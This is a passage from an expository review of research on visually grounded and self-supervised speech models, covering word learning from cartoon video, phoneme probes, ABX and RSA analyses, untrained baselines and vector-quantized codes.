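The network learned only from the dialogue, about ten hours of it, cut into 15,666 clips averaging 2.3 seconds without regard to where words or sentences began. The speech branch was a pretrained Wav2Vec2, and the video branch was a network already trained to recognise human actions. Training used the same kind of margin loss as in 2017. Sound and video from the same moment counted as a match, whether or not the characters were talking about what was happening.

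Nikolaus and colleagues tested the network on the narrator's speech. With dialogue, the network could have matched George's voice with pictures of George without using the meaning of the words. The narrator has the same voice in every clip, and that voice did not occur in the training data. Given a piece of narration, the network ranked the right clip among the top ten of 100 in 73% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. It chose the right clip over one other clip of the same length 91% of the time. Nikolaus and colleagues modelled this second test on experiments in which infants hear a word and look at one of two pictures.

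A network could do well on these tests by recognising just a few words. Nikolaus and colleagues therefore tested words individually, using pairs of phrases from the transcripts that differ in one word, such as "Peppa loves jumping" and "George loves jumping". The network received the first phrase and had to choose between the clips that went with the two phrases, then did the same for the second phrase. A network that always chose the clip with Peppa would get one right and one wrong. A word's score is the network's accuracy over all trials in which that word was either the right answer or the wrong one.

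| Version of the network | Nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80% | 79% |
| Wav2Vec2 fixed during training on the cartoon | 72% | 71% |
| Only the speech branch pretrained | 75% | 75% |
| Only the video branch pretrained | 69% | 69% |
| Neither branch pretrained | 56% | 56% |
| Video frames in random order at test | 79% | 78% |

Words for concrete things with a consistent appearance, such as "ice", "box" and "sand", did best, while "house", "car" and "cake" did worst. The cartoon shows houses from outside and inside, and characters talk about going to someone's house before they get there. "Cake" can accompany images of a whole cake, a slice, dough or crumbs.

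The score for verbs is surprising, given that Imaginet hardly used them. The network probably recognised verbs from what the scenes looked like rather than from motion, since shuffling the frames made almost no difference. The clips in this test lasted only 0.44 seconds on average, or four to five frames, so they showed little motion. Frame order did matter in the tests with longer clips.

Without pretraining, ten hours of cartoon were not enough. Wav2Vec2 had already learned from hundreds of hours of audiobooks, and the video branch from labelled actions. Nikolaus and colleagues acknowledge that no child learns this way. Still, the audiobooks had no pictures, so any links the network had between words and scenes came from the dialogue.

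Researchers have since moved from cartoons to recordings of children's lives. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) used 2,441 hours of video that 48 children recorded with head-mounted cameras. The models' word representations had some human-like semantic structure, but their learning followed a very different course from children's. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) reports that current designs fail on this kind of video, where speech and picture often don't match. Its models learned from automatic transcripts, so they didn't have to find words in the sound. The Peppa Pig network is therefore still unusual in learning from raw speech and loosely matched video together.

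### Word meanings or only word forms

These networks learn which sounds go with which pictures. If the meaning of "dog" is what dogs look like, the networks learn some meanings too. But people also know that "dog" is much closer in meaning to "puppy" than to "dig". A network could match spoken words with pictures and still organise its activations mainly by sound.

Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, made this comparison for Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and related models, which learn without pictures. They cut single words out of recordings, averaged each word's activations and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of words. In every layer of every model, synonyms were more similar than random pairs, but words that sound alike were much more similar than synonyms.

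The errors of an earlier network suggest that pictures can help networks learn what words mean. In 2017, Herman Kamper and colleagues trained a network to find spoken captions containing a keyword, using labels that an image classifier had given to the pictures. According to Chrupała's survey, the network often confused words with related meanings, such as "boys" and "children", which sound nothing alike.

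Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025), in *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, made a more direct comparison at the University of Amsterdam. They compared Wav2Vec2 with FaST-VGS+, which starts as a copy of Wav2Vec2 and then learns from spoken captions paired with pictures, so any difference between the two models must come from the extra training. For text, they compared BERT, a widely used transformer, with VG-BERT, a version that had also learned from pictures.

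In a repeat of Choi and colleagues' test, training with pictures made the speech model's activations for different recordings of the same word much more similar. Activations for synonyms did not become more similar, and in the later layers they became slightly less similar. The model's activations did become more like those of text models. But text models receive the same token each time a word occurs, so a speech model can become more like them just by recognising words more reliably.

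Next, Sauter and colleagues took nine groups of words with related meanings, such as vegetables, vehicles and emotions, all spoken by one person. They looked for the eight directions in each layer's activations that best separated the groups, then measured how well the words clustered along those directions using the silhouette coefficient. This score ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when words are close to their own group and far from the others. The table gives the average score for each model's best layer.

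| Model | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| FaST-VGS+ (with pictures) | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| BERT | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| VG-BERT (with pictures) | 0.62 | 0.42 |

Training with pictures helped the text model, BERT, but seems to have harmed the speech model, Wav2Vec2. Sauter and colleagues suggest that visual training can refine semantic structure that is already prominent, as in BERT. In Wav2Vec2, this structure takes up only a small part of the activations, mostly in the middle layers, and visual training disrupts it.

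The scores are hard to believe, because they would mean that a network trained only on audiobook recordings groups abstract words by meaning better than BERT does. With only 117 words and 768 activations per word, a method that is given the right groups can find directions that separate them even if the activations contain little information about meaning. Sauter and colleagues repeated the analysis with one group left out at a time, which shows that no single group drives the result, but not that the directions would work for new words. The claim that pictures damage semantic structure is therefore uncertain. The claim that they fail to improve it is better supported, because the synonym test involves no fitting and also showed no benefit. Both results come from a single visually trained speech model.

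These results do not contradict the 2017 findings. Chrupała and colleagues tested whole captions in a network trained only to match speech with pictures, while Sauter and colleagues tested isolated words in FaST-VGS+, which was also still being trained to predict hidden audio. The content of the pictures may matter too. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) found that, of the models compared, AV-HuBERT, which learns from video of the speaker's lips, agreed least with semantic and syntactic properties of words. Lips show how a word sounds but not what it refers to, so the model may be able to fill in hidden audio without learning much about meaning.

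Huo and Dunbar (2026) point out in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* that if a model represents meaning in a few dimensions and sound in hundreds, the cosine between whole vectors will mostly reflect sound, however good the information about meaning is. Probes can find that information, but they can also overstate what the model has learned about words. A probe that identifies "cat" may just be recognising the phonemes /k/, /æ/ and /t/, and once it has identified the word, it can itself learn that "cat" is a noun and an animal.

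Huo and Dunbar, of the University of Toronto, therefore removed the phonemes before looking for words. They estimated the average activations for each phoneme and subtracted them from every frame of that phoneme. A frame from the middle of "cat", for example, loses whatever it shares with other frames of /æ/. In the middle layers of HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, this cut the accuracy of a phoneme probe from around 85% to under 30%. Always guessing the most common phoneme would give about 12%. They did the same for sequences of two and three phonemes.

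On the original activations, a probe could identify the word a single frame belonged to with just over 90% accuracy in the best layers, which were layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of Wav2Vec2. Subtracting single phonemes hardly changed the pattern. Subtracting three-phoneme sequences lowered accuracy substantially in most layers. In the best layers it mainly affected words of three to six phonemes, and accuracy there was still well above that of guessing from three phonemes.

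So each frame contains information about the whole word, not only about the sounds next to it. Huo and Dunbar take this as strong evidence that the models treat words as units, but they note that it does not show what the models encode about those words. The claim about units may also be too strong, because they did not remove sequences longer than three phonemes. They accept that a frame could still contain enough information about more distant sounds to identify a long word.

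The newest evidence on sentence meaning comes from *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (Krahn and Fosler-Lussier, 2026), which studied nine speech models and 76 languages. The researchers trained a linear probe to map a model's activations for a spoken sentence to a text model's vector for the English version, then checked whether the English sentence with the nearest vector was the right one. Apart from names, sounds alone are of little use for matching sentences in other languages to English. In several languages with plenty of recordings, the two strongest models were right more than 75% of the time, even though they had learned from audio without text or pictures, but accuracy was far lower for most languages.

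One of the best models, w2v-BERT 2.0, was right 36% of the time across languages when its frames were combined with a simple average, and 52% of the time with an attention-weighted average like the one in the 2017 network. The information about meaning is concentrated in certain frames, and plain averaging dilutes it. Choi and colleagues and Sauter and colleagues both relied mainly on plain averages, but they averaged within single words, where there is less to dilute.

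Krahn and Fosler-Lussier also tested WavLM, which was trained only on English. It was right for 13% of sentences in other languages, and for 48% in Bible recordings with a single reader per language. WavLM can't have learned what sentences mean in languages it was never trained on, so the probe must have learned to connect sound patterns with meanings during its own training. This may also explain part of the other models' results.

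## Measuring phonemes in the layers of a speech model

The tests of the 2017 speech network described so far used whole captions. Individual phonemes are harder to study, because a phoneme's sound depends on its neighbours. The /d/ in /di/ and the /d/ in /du/ differ acoustically, and people notice the difference when they hear the consonants cut out of their syllables. In the full syllables, they hear the same /d/ twice. If a network represents phonemes, its activations for the two /d/ sounds should also be similar, even though it learned only from captions and pictures.

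*Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała, 2017) describes four experiments that looked for such representations. The experiments used the version of the network trained on synthetic captions. It has a convolutional layer, five recurrent layers and an attention-weighted average that produces the final utterance vector.

### Decoding phonemes with a probe

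Training a probe, also called a diagnostic classifier, does not change the network. If the probe predicts a linguistic property well for examples it was not trained on, the activations must contain information about that property.

Alishahi and colleagues took 5,000 captions from the validation set and used a forced aligner called Gentle to locate the phonemes. For each layer, they averaged the activations over each phoneme's duration, which gave one vector x per phoneme, with 512 numbers in the case of a recurrent layer. Their probe was a logistic regression. It computes a score for every phoneme k from the vector and converts the scores into probabilities:

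P(k | x) = exp(w_k · x + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · x + b_j)

Training adjusts the weights w and constants b to give the correct phoneme a high probability, and penalizes large weights to limit overfitting. Each layer had its own probe, trained on two thirds of the data and tested on the rest.

Always guessing the most common phoneme would be wrong 89% of the time. A probe on MFCC features did much better, and a probe on the convolutional layer had about the same error rate as the MFCC probe. Errors fell sharply in the recurrent layers. They were lowest in layers 1 and 2 and rose again towards the top, though even layer 5 kept a good deal of information about phonemes. A chart in the slides for the talk *Encoding of Phonology in an RNN model of Grounded Speech* shows the error rates between roughly 30% and 50%.

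Some of the gain over MFCC features may come from context. The MFCC average covers only the phoneme itself, while a recurrent layer also carries information about earlier sounds. Captions repeat the same words, so a probe could partly predict a phoneme from the sounds before it.

### The ABX test

The second experiment avoids this problem by using isolated syllables, and it needs no trained probe. It applies the ABX test, which Thomas Schatz and colleagues introduced in 2013 to evaluate speech features. Each trial compares three items, A, B and X, and checks whether X is closer to the one it should resemble than to the other.

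In the paper's example, A is "be" (/bi/), B is "me" (/mi/) and X is "my" (/maɪ/). A and B differ in one phoneme, and so do B and X, but A and X have no phoneme in common. X should therefore be closer to B. The trial counts as correct if

distance(A, X) > distance(B, X)

where the distance is the Euclidean distance between the syllables' vectors. Suppose that a layer had only two activations and gave (1, 4) for "be", (4, 4) for "me" and (5, 2) for "my". The distance from "be" to "my" would be √(16 + 4) ≈ 4.5 and the distance from "me" to "my" √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.2, so the trial would be correct. Guessing would give 50%.

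"My" has a different vowel from both of the other syllables, so the trial depends only on the /m/. The network has to represent /m/ similarly before two different vowels. In other trials, the shared phoneme is the vowel.

Alishahi and colleagues listed the consonant-vowel syllables that occur in American English. They left out those they couldn't spell unambiguously for the speech synthesiser, such as /baʊ/, and formed all 34,288 possible triples from the rest.

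| Representation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MFCC features | 0.72 |
| Convolutional layer | 0.73 |
| Recurrent layer 1 | 0.83 |
| Recurrent layer 2 | 0.84 |
| Recurrent layer 3 | 0.80 |
| Recurrent layer 4 | 0.77 |
| Recurrent layer 5 | 0.75 |
| Final utterance vector | 0.67 |

The pattern matches the probe's, so context alone is less likely to explain the probe's results. The final vector did worse than the MFCC features fed into the network. That makes sense for a vector trained to match pictures, although the network was never trained on isolated syllables, and most of them don't describe anything visible.

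Many of these trials are fairly easy, because a crude difference such as hiss against hum is enough to separate phonemes like /s/ and /m/. Telling /s/ from /f/ takes finer detail, because both are fricatives, made by forcing air through a narrow gap. Alishahi and colleagues therefore looked separately at trials in which the competing phonemes belonged to the same class. The network's layers still did better than MFCC features. Vowels were especially easy to tell apart, but accuracy on them fell the most in the higher layers. Accuracy on fricatives and approximants (sounds like /l/ and /w/) started low and peaked around recurrent layer 2. The results for nasals and affricates were erratic, probably because there were few trials. English has only two affricates, the first sounds of "chin" and "gin", and only two of its three nasals can begin a syllable.

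### How the phonemes cluster

For the third experiment, Alishahi and colleagues averaged the vectors for all occurrences of each phoneme in the validation set, which gave one vector per phoneme in each layer. They first measured the distances between all pairs of phonemes and compared them with the distances between the same phonemes' MFCC features. The two sets of distances were correlated in every layer, most strongly in the lower ones. Bahar Khalighinejad and colleagues had found something similar in electrical recordings of brain activity in people listening to speech.

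They then built a tree by agglomerative clustering. The procedure starts with each phoneme in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time until only one is left. Under Ward's criterion, which they used, it always chooses the merger that adds least to the total squared distance between the phonemes and the centres of their clusters. Merging two clusters with m and n members and centres a and b adds

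mn / (m + n) × ‖a − b‖²

In the first recurrent layer, the branches of the tree largely matched the classes that linguists use: vowels, approximants, nasals, plosives, fricatives and affricates. The main exception was that vowels pronounced with rounded lips and the tongue pulled back were mixed with /b/ and /g/, which is a reasonable error because these sounds share some lip or tongue positions.

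To compare the layers, Alishahi and colleagues cut each tree into as many clusters as there are classes and computed the adjusted Rand index. This index measures how often a pair of items is together in both groupings or apart in both, corrected for chance, so random groupings score about 0 and identical ones score 1. The score dropped from the MFCC features to the convolutional layer and rose markedly at recurrent layer 1. The researchers suspect that the drop comes from averaging combined with coarser timing, since the convolutional layer produces only one vector for every three MFCC slices.

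The clustering is weaker evidence of learning than the ABX scores are. Linguists define these classes by how people produce the sounds, and sounds produced in similar ways tend to have similar spectra. A tree built from the audio alone will therefore reflect the classes to some extent.

### Synonyms and the attention layer

The last experiment used pairs of words such as "photo" and "picture", which have almost the same meaning but sound different. A probe should easily detect which of the two words a caption contained if the caption's vector encodes sound, but should fail if the vector encodes only meaning.

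Alishahi and colleagues found candidate pairs in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and kept 21 pairs of nouns, two of verbs and two of adjectives. They excluded spelling variants such as "donut" and "doughnut", and required both words to occur more than 20 times in the validation captions. For each caption with one of the words, they synthesised a second version with the other, as in "a girl looking at a photo" and "a girl looking at a picture". The two words occurred equally often and in the same sentences, so the rest of the caption could not reveal which word it contained. They trained a logistic regression for each pair and each layer, on an average of 672 utterances.

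The probes made few errors on any of the recurrent layers, including the top one, and did better on these layers than on MFCC features. They made many more errors on the final utterance vector. Alishahi and colleagues conclude that the attention layer filters out much of the phonological form and keeps the meaning.

The final vector is a weighted average of the top layer's activations, and the vector for the top layer is a plain average of the same activations, so the loss must come mainly from the weights. The attention layer presumably gives little weight to the moments when the activations carry the most detail about sound.

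The final vector still keeps some of the difference between synonyms. In the slides, its error rates reach only about 30%, while guessing would give 50%. Part of the remaining difference may be meaning rather than sound, because few synonyms are perfect. If people write "rug" and "carpet" for slightly different floors, keeping the two words apart could help a network trained on pictures.

### From one synthetic voice to recorded speech

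All four experiments used a single synthetic voice. This made the stimuli easy to control but removed most of the variation that makes phonemes hard to recognise. Alishahi and colleagues left open whether a network trained on natural, noisy recordings could learn phoneme representations that hold across speakers.

Results from later models have largely settled this. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Marvin Lavechin and colleagues trained a network to predict upcoming sound in audiobooks, without pictures. The network reached 75% on an ABX test after 50 hours of speech and over 81% after 3,200 hours. These scores aren't comparable with the Tilburg ones, because in this version of the test X contains the same three-phoneme sequence as the correct item, taken from another recording, so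 the network doesn't have to cope with a new neighbouring vowel.

In Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, phonemes are easiest to identify in the middle and upper layers. When Shen and colleagues probed Wav2Vec2, accuracy on speech sounds rose from 40% at the input to the transformer to a peak of 70% in layer 9, then dropped to 43% in layer 11. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained both models from scratch and tested them on TIMIT, a collection of sentences read by 630 Americans. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, peaked at 0.83 in layer 8 of Wav2Vec2 and at 0.76 in layer 9 of HuBERT.

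The training task probably explains much of the difference from the 2017 network. Keeping phoneme information in the upper layers helps a network predict hidden audio, but helps little in matching a caption to a picture. The details of the task matter too. Tanibata and colleagues found that phonemes were easiest to identify in layer 5 at the end of HuBERT's first round of training. The second round starts from a fresh network and uses improved labels, and after the same number of training steps the best layer was 9.

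The ranking of phoneme classes also differs. Vowels were the easiest class for the 2017 network, but in HuBERT nasals (0.82) and fricatives (0.81) scored higher than vowels (0.75), and plosives scored lowest (0.71). The two studies used different voices and tests, so this may not reflect a difference between the networks.

### Information that the network may not use

Shen and colleagues give an example of why a probe's success does not show what a network uses. They fine-tuned Wav2Vec2 to recognise speakers and found that a probe could still identify speech sounds from its top layers well above the baseline. They then used a regression, which they call an encoding probe, to reconstruct the activations from known properties of the audio. The reconstruction of the top layers failed almost completely without the speaker's identity but hardly got worse without information about speech sounds,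 which therefore accounted for a negligible part of the activations.

This still doesn't show that the model ignores speech sounds, since a network could rely on a faint signal. Shen and colleagues note that their method is observational too. To find out whether a network uses a phoneme, researchers have to change it inside the network and look at the output. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) describes such a test for a network that repeats words. Researchers edit the network's internal state as if one phoneme had been replaced, then check whether the unchanged decoder produces the altered word. For the 2017 network, an equivalent would be to turn the /b/ of "bear" into a /p/ inside one layer and see whether the network retrieves pictures of pears. The Tilburg study did not include such an experiment.

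### Several phonemes in one frame

The other weakness of the 2017 method was that it averaged over the duration of each phoneme. A /b/ is a short closure followed by a burst, and the average of the two resembles neither. Alishahi and colleagues suspected that this had especially hurt the MFCC features.

Two studies led by Kwanghee Choi of the University of Texas at Austin, who had also led the 2024 comparison of synonyms with sound-alike words, look at how speech models arrange phonemes. In the first, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested whether the difference between two sounds is itself a meaningful vector. The vocal folds vibrate in /d/ and /b/ but not in /t/ and /p/. If a model has a direction for this property, called voicing, then

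vector(/d/) − vector(/t/) + vector(/p/) ≈ vector(/b/)

An analogy counted as successful if the computed vector was more similar to /b/ than other phonemes are on average, though less similar than another recording of /b/. This standard is lenient because /d/ and /p/ already resemble /b/. Even so, only 19% of the 236 sets of four sounds from TIMIT passed with MFCC features. In each model's best layer, 94% passed for HuBERT, 92% for the related model WavLM and 61% for Wav2Vec2.

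Choi and colleagues also added multiples of the voicing vector to WavLM's activations and turned the result back into sound with a separate network they had trained. Larger multiples made the consonant more voiced. This shows that the vector carries usable information about voicing, but because the separate network produced the sound, it doesn't show that WavLM itself relies on that information.

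That study averaged over the frames of each phoneme, as the Tilburg group had done. The second study, *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, March 2026), repeated the test with only the middle frame of each phoneme. The analogies worked about as well, and often better. A single frame is therefore enough, at least in these models, where every frame can carry information from the surrounding audio.

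The middle frame also contained information about the phonemes before and after it. Simply adding up the properties of the three phonemes would not show which of them was voiced, so Choi and colleagues proposed that each position has its own set of directions, at right angles to the others. For example, if voicing of the current phoneme points along (1, 0) and voicing of the previous one along (0, 1), then a frame with (1, 0) means that only the current phoneme is voiced, (0, 1) that only the previous one is, and (1, 1) that both are.

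To test this, they computed a voicing vector for each position. For the current phoneme, they averaged the middle frames of all voiced consonants and subtracted the average for voiceless ones. For the previous phoneme, they grouped middle frames by whether the preceding consonant was voiced. They did this for eight properties, including nasality and lip rounding, and for positions up to two phonemes away. Vectors for different positions were nearly orthogonal, with cosines near 0, while vectors for the same position were much more similar to one another. This held to some degree in every layer of all three models. The vectors were also shorter for more distant phonemes, so a frame reflects its own phoneme most strongly.

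The positions seem to follow the phonemes rather than a fixed stretch of time. In WavLM's last layer, as the frames pass from one phoneme to the next, the evidence that the "next" phoneme is voiced falls and the evidence that the "current" one is voiced rises. On average, the two curves cross at the boundary marked by human annotators. The averages could cross there even if individual transitions were scattered evenly around the boundary. In the one full sentence that Choi and colleagues plot, many changes line up with the boundaries, but some are weaker or less regular.

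These findings affect how to interpret the older measurements. A probe can identify a phoneme from a frame outside that phoneme. The ABX test has the weakness that Huo and Dunbar noted for cosines between whole vectors. The /m/ of "me" and the /m/ of "my" can look far apart because the following vowels differ, even if the model represents the /m/ itself the same way.

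## Checking whether the measurements reflect learning

A probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Before training, a network's weights are random, but its layers still compute activations from the audio, and different sounds usually produce different activations. Given enough examples, a probe can learn which activations go with which phoneme. Its success then shows only that the phonemes differ in the audio and that the random layers preserved some of the difference.

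Engineers exploit this effect in reservoir computing, where they pass a signal through a recurrent network with fixed random weights and train only a simple model on the activations. This amounts to probing an untrained network. The 2017 phoneme experiments in Tilburg compared the trained network with MFCC features, but not with an untrained baseline (the same network with random weights). Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) point out in *Analyzing analytical methods* that other phoneme studies also lacked this baseline, and they test which methods can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

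### Representational similarity analysis

Besides probes, they tested representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008. RSA can compare two descriptions that have no units in common, such as a network's activations and a phonemic transcript, because it uses only the similarities between pairs of items. The score is the correlation between the two sets of similarities:

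RSA = correlation of A(i, j) with P(i, j) over pairs of utterances i and j

Here A(i, j) is the cosine between the activation vectors of the two utterances, and P(i, j) is the similarity of their phoneme strings:

P(i, j) = 1 − edit distance(i, j) / length of the longer string

As an invented example, take four one-word utterances and a network whose averaged activations are (5, 0) for "cat", (4, 3) for "cap", (3, 4) for "map" and (0, 5) for "mud". Each word has three phonemes, and there are six pairs:

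| Pair | Edit distance | String similarity | Cosine of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, cap | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat, map | 2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| cat, mud | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| cap, map | 1 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| cap, mud | 3 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| map, mud | 2 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.77. It would be higher if "cap" and "mud", which share no phonemes, had less similar activations.

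We can now add a third activation that depends only on the speaker, 5 for one voice and −5 for another. If one person says "cat" and "mud" and the other says "cap" and "map", the correlation drops to 0.27. The first two activations haven't changed, so a probe could still identify the words just as easily. RSA therefore gives a high score only when phonemes account for most of the differences between activations, while a probe can succeed if the information is present anywhere in them.

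### Three networks with and without training

Chrupała and colleagues analysed three networks. The first, a transformer speech recogniser with 12 encoder layers, was trained on LibriSpeech and had a word error rate of 2.6% on clean recordings. The second, a visually grounded model with four GRU layers, was a successor to the 2017 network and was trained on the human-spoken captions in Flickr8K. Since these two differ in design and task, they built a third network, a recogniser with nearly the same layers as the visually grounded model, and trained it to transcribe the same captions. Its word error rate was higher, at 24.4%, because they designed it for the comparison rather than for accuracy.

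Leaving out the transformer's two convolutional layers, whose output was too large, they ran four analyses on each network's layers, once with trained and once with random weights:

- A probe on single frames predicted the phoneme from the activations at one time step.
- RSA on single frames correlated the cosine between two frames with a 1 if they belonged to the same phoneme and a 0 if they did not.
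- A probe on pooled utterances predicted, for each phoneme, whether it occurred anywhere in the utterance.
- RSA on pooled utterances worked as in the example above.

For pooling, they tried a plain average over time and an attention-weighted average with weights trained for the analysis. The attention-weighted average gave more erratic results because its weights were hard to train well. They scored each probe by the proportion by which it reduced the error rate of always guessing the most common answer. If that guess is wrong 80% of the time and the probe is wrong 20% of the time, the score is (80 − 20) / 80 = 0.75.

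In the transformer, phonemes were clearest in the layers shortly before the last one. Every method except RSA on single frames clearly distinguished the trained network from the untrained one.

In the visually grounded network, most of the analyses gave the highest scores in layers 3 and 4, the top two. In the 2017 network, phonemes were clearest in the first two of five recurrent layers. The two networks differ in their layers and training speech, so the experiments can't show why the scores peaked in different places. On pooled utterances, the trained network scored higher than the untrained one from the first recurrent layer onward. But on single frames, the probe did almost as well on the untrained network as on the trained one in every layer. The recurrent recogniser showed the same pattern, though its probes on pooled utterances scored higher than the visually grounded network's, probably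 because its task depends more directly on phonemes.

Captions with similar phoneme strings tend to describe similar photographs, so a layer that encoded only the picture's content might still get a high RSA score. To test this, Chrupała and colleagues predicted string similarity from the similarity of the photographs, then added the similarity of the activations as a second predictor and measured how much the error fell. It fell substantially for the top layers, so the pictures alone do not explain the result.

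The methods disagree partly because of how untrained networks work. Even with random weights, each layer of a recurrent network recombines the features of the sound and adds some context. This effect accumulates across layers, so phonemes became easier for a single-frame probe to identify in the higher layers of the untrained recurrent networks. An untrained transformer mixes all positions at random from the first layer, so its scores stayed flat across layers. Averaging over a whole utterance pulls the activations of an untrained recurrent network towards zero, leaving a pooled method little information to use.

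RSA on single frames gave low scores for both trained and untrained networks, possibly because two frames rarely belong to the same phoneme. With 40 equally common phonemes, only one pair in 40 would match. If the cosine similarities followed a bell curve, the correlation could not exceed about 0.37, even if every matching pair were more similar than every non-matching pair.

The paper's two main recommendations are to always report results for an untrained network and to use pooled methods alongside the usual probes on single frames. Chrupała and colleagues also warn against relying on any single method. With only the frame-level probe, they would have concluded that training a recurrent network hardly affects how it encodes phonemes.

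The first recommendation is well supported, but the case for pooling is weaker. Chrupała and colleagues treat a clear gap between trained and untrained networks as a sign of a good method. But phonemes may in fact be easy to identify from single time steps of an untrained recurrent network, as the frame-level probe's results suggest. The pooled methods show a larger gap partly because averaging removes information from the untrained network's activations, so the size of that gap does not directly measure learning.

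### Turning activations into codes

Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language*, extended the comparison to networks whose activations are meant to resemble linguistic symbols. These networks contain a vector quantization layer, which has a codebook of K vectors e_1 to e_K. The layer replaces each incoming vector h with the nearest vector in the codebook:

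code(h) = the k for which ‖h − e_k‖ is smallest

Suppose the codebook contains (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The vector (3, 1) is about 3.2, 1.4 and 4.2 away from them, so it gets code 2, and the next layer receives (4, 0). The codebook vectors are learned along with the rest of the network. Because small changes to h usually leave the code unchanged, ordinary training can't adjust the layers below. Programmers get around this by computing the adjustments as if the layer had copied its input. An utterance becomes a string of codes, and other researchers had claimed that such codes correspond to phonemes or words.

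Higy and colleagues used two kinds of network. One was self-supervised and learned to reconstruct the sound of about 15 hours of speech. The other was visually grounded, with the quantization layer after the first, second or third of its four GRU layers. They varied the codebook from 32 to 1,024 codes and trained each version three times, for a total of 72 trained networks. They also measured untrained versions.

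They compared four measures of how well the codes match phonemes. The probe predicted the phoneme from the code of a single frame. RSA compared whole utterances, using edit distance for the code strings as well as the phoneme strings. The ABX test used three-phoneme segments, such as two recordings of /beg/ and one of /bag/. The fourth measure, normalised mutual information (NMI), is

NMI = 2 × I(codes; phonemes) / (H(codes) + H(phonemes))

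where H is the uncertainty about a frame's code or phoneme, and I is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. NMI is 0 if codes and phonemes are unrelated and 1 if each code corresponds to exactly one phoneme and each phoneme to exactly one code. For codes, a probe adds little to this, since its accuracy depends on nearly the same statistics, and the two measures gave very similar results.

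For the visually grounded network, probe and NMI scores were highest with large codebooks and a quantization layer after GRU layer 1 or 2. RSA scores were about as high at layer 3 as at layer 2, were highest with medium-sized codebooks at layer 1, and were very low for untrained networks. Higy and colleagues attribute these differences to RSA's sensitivity to other information, as in the example with two speakers. In support of this explanation, a classifier could identify speakers from the codes at layer 1, especially with large codebooks, but hardly at all from those at layer 3.

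The networks also performed better with large codebooks. Most versions were worse at finding the right photograph than a network without quantization, but those with 512 or 1,024 codes after layer 1 were not.

In the self-supervised network, codebook size made little difference to the probe and NMI scores, but RSA and ABX scores fell as the codebook grew. With 1,024 codes, the trained network did about as well on the ABX test as an untrained one, so that test alone would not have shown that the network had learned anything.

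### Why short segments penalise large codebooks

Much of the disagreement between ABX and RSA scores for the visually grounded network came from differences in the audio used rather than in the formulas. Across versions of the network, ABX scores had a correlation of only 0.16 with RSA scores computed on complete utterances. When Higy and colleagues computed RSA on the same three-phoneme segments as the ABX test, the correlation was 0.93.

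The network had learned from whole captions, so it might have handled isolated segments poorly. To check this, the researchers ran it on whole captions and extracted the code strings for the ABX test from the output. The correlation with RSA on complete utterances was still only 0.14, so the problem lies in comparing such short strings.

Suppose a small codebook encodes both recordings of /beg/ as 5-9-2 and the recording of /bag/ as 5-7-2. The two recordings of /beg/ are at distance 0 from each other and 1/3 from /bag/, so the trial is correct. A large codebook may have several codes for variants of one phoneme, so the recordings of /beg/ might instead become 511-87-903 and 240-618-35, and /bag/ 702-449-16. No two strings share a code, so every distance is 1, and the tie counts as half an error. But codes 87 and 618 might both occur only in the vowel of "beg", and a probe or NMI would detect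 that.

The measured distances fit this explanation. Higy and colleagues calculated their skewness, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and strongly negative when most values are clustered at the high end. With the quantization layer after layer 1, the skewness was 0.04 for whole utterances and 32 codes, −1.66 for short segments and 32 codes, and −7.92 for short segments and 1,024 codes. In the self-supervised network, it went no lower than −2.79, and ABX and RSA agreed closely whatever the length of the recordings. They suggest that this is because the self-supervised network's codes depend on a short stretch of sound, while the recurrent layers of the other network use the whole utterance.

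They advise using a probe or NMI for short segments, especially when comparing codebooks of different sizes. They also recommend checking any result with several methods. The codes were far from being phonemes, with the highest RSA score around 0.3 and the highest NMI slightly above 0.25.

### Baselines in later studies

An untrained baseline matters more for some properties than for others. Tanibata and colleagues probed Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT after only 100 training steps, when the models had learned very little. The F1 score for detecting phoneme boundaries was already 0.65 to 0.68, and hundreds of thousands of further steps raised it only to 0.79 for Wav2Vec2 and 0.76 for HuBERT. The score for identifying phonemes rose from about 0.18 to 0.83 for Wav2Vec2 and 0.76 for HuBERT. The final scores for the two tasks are similar, but training accounts for most of the phoneme identification score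 and only a little of the boundary detection score.

An untrained network can also be too weak a baseline. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, used RSA to compare the arrangement of vowels in 27 representations with their arrangement by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which reflect the position of the tongue. The median score over 15 languages was 0.90 for trained speech and audio models and 0.50 for untrained networks. Simple spectral features, such as those used in older speech systems, scored 0.85. Training had therefore mostly restored an arrangement that the random layers had made harder to recover. Spectral features have a natural advantage here because the resonances are properties of the spectrum, so trained models might outscore them by more on abstract properties. A study of speech still needs both an untrained network, to show what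 training changed, and acoustic features, to show whether the network improved on its input.

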